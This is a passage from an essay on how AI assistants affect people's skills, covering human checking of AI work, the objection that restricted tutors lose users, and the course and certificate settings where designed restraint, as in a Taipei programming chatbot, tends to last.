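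People can sometimes check work without being able to do the whole job. An editor can improve a novel she couldn't have written, and a programmer can run automatic tests on code. Yet the developers who learned a new library with AI fell furthest behind in finding errors. Employers could protect this skill by having people check some work that contains known mistakes, which would also show whether the human check is reliable.

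### The objection that restricted tools lose users

An assistant can't teach anyone who has stopped using it, and some students abandon restricted tutors or switch off their limits. Access alone isn't enough either. Adak and colleagues describe a study by Oreopoulos and Low in which long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, did not automatically lead to substantive tutoring conversations.

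A company that limits its assistant may lose users to competitors that don't. In Ellis and colleagues' study, however, most participants preferred the assistant that did less. But they benefited immediately, because they had fewer bad suggestions to read and delete. With a tutor that withholds a correct answer, users do more work now in exchange for skill later, which is much harder to sell.

Restraint is therefore most likely to last where people have already accepted a reason for it, as in a course, an apprenticeship or a training period at work. The Taipei chatbot avoided giving answers until students had made a substantial effort, and they had to solve each problem before moving on. They had a certificate to earn and an exam to pass without AI, so they also had a practical reason to learn to program.
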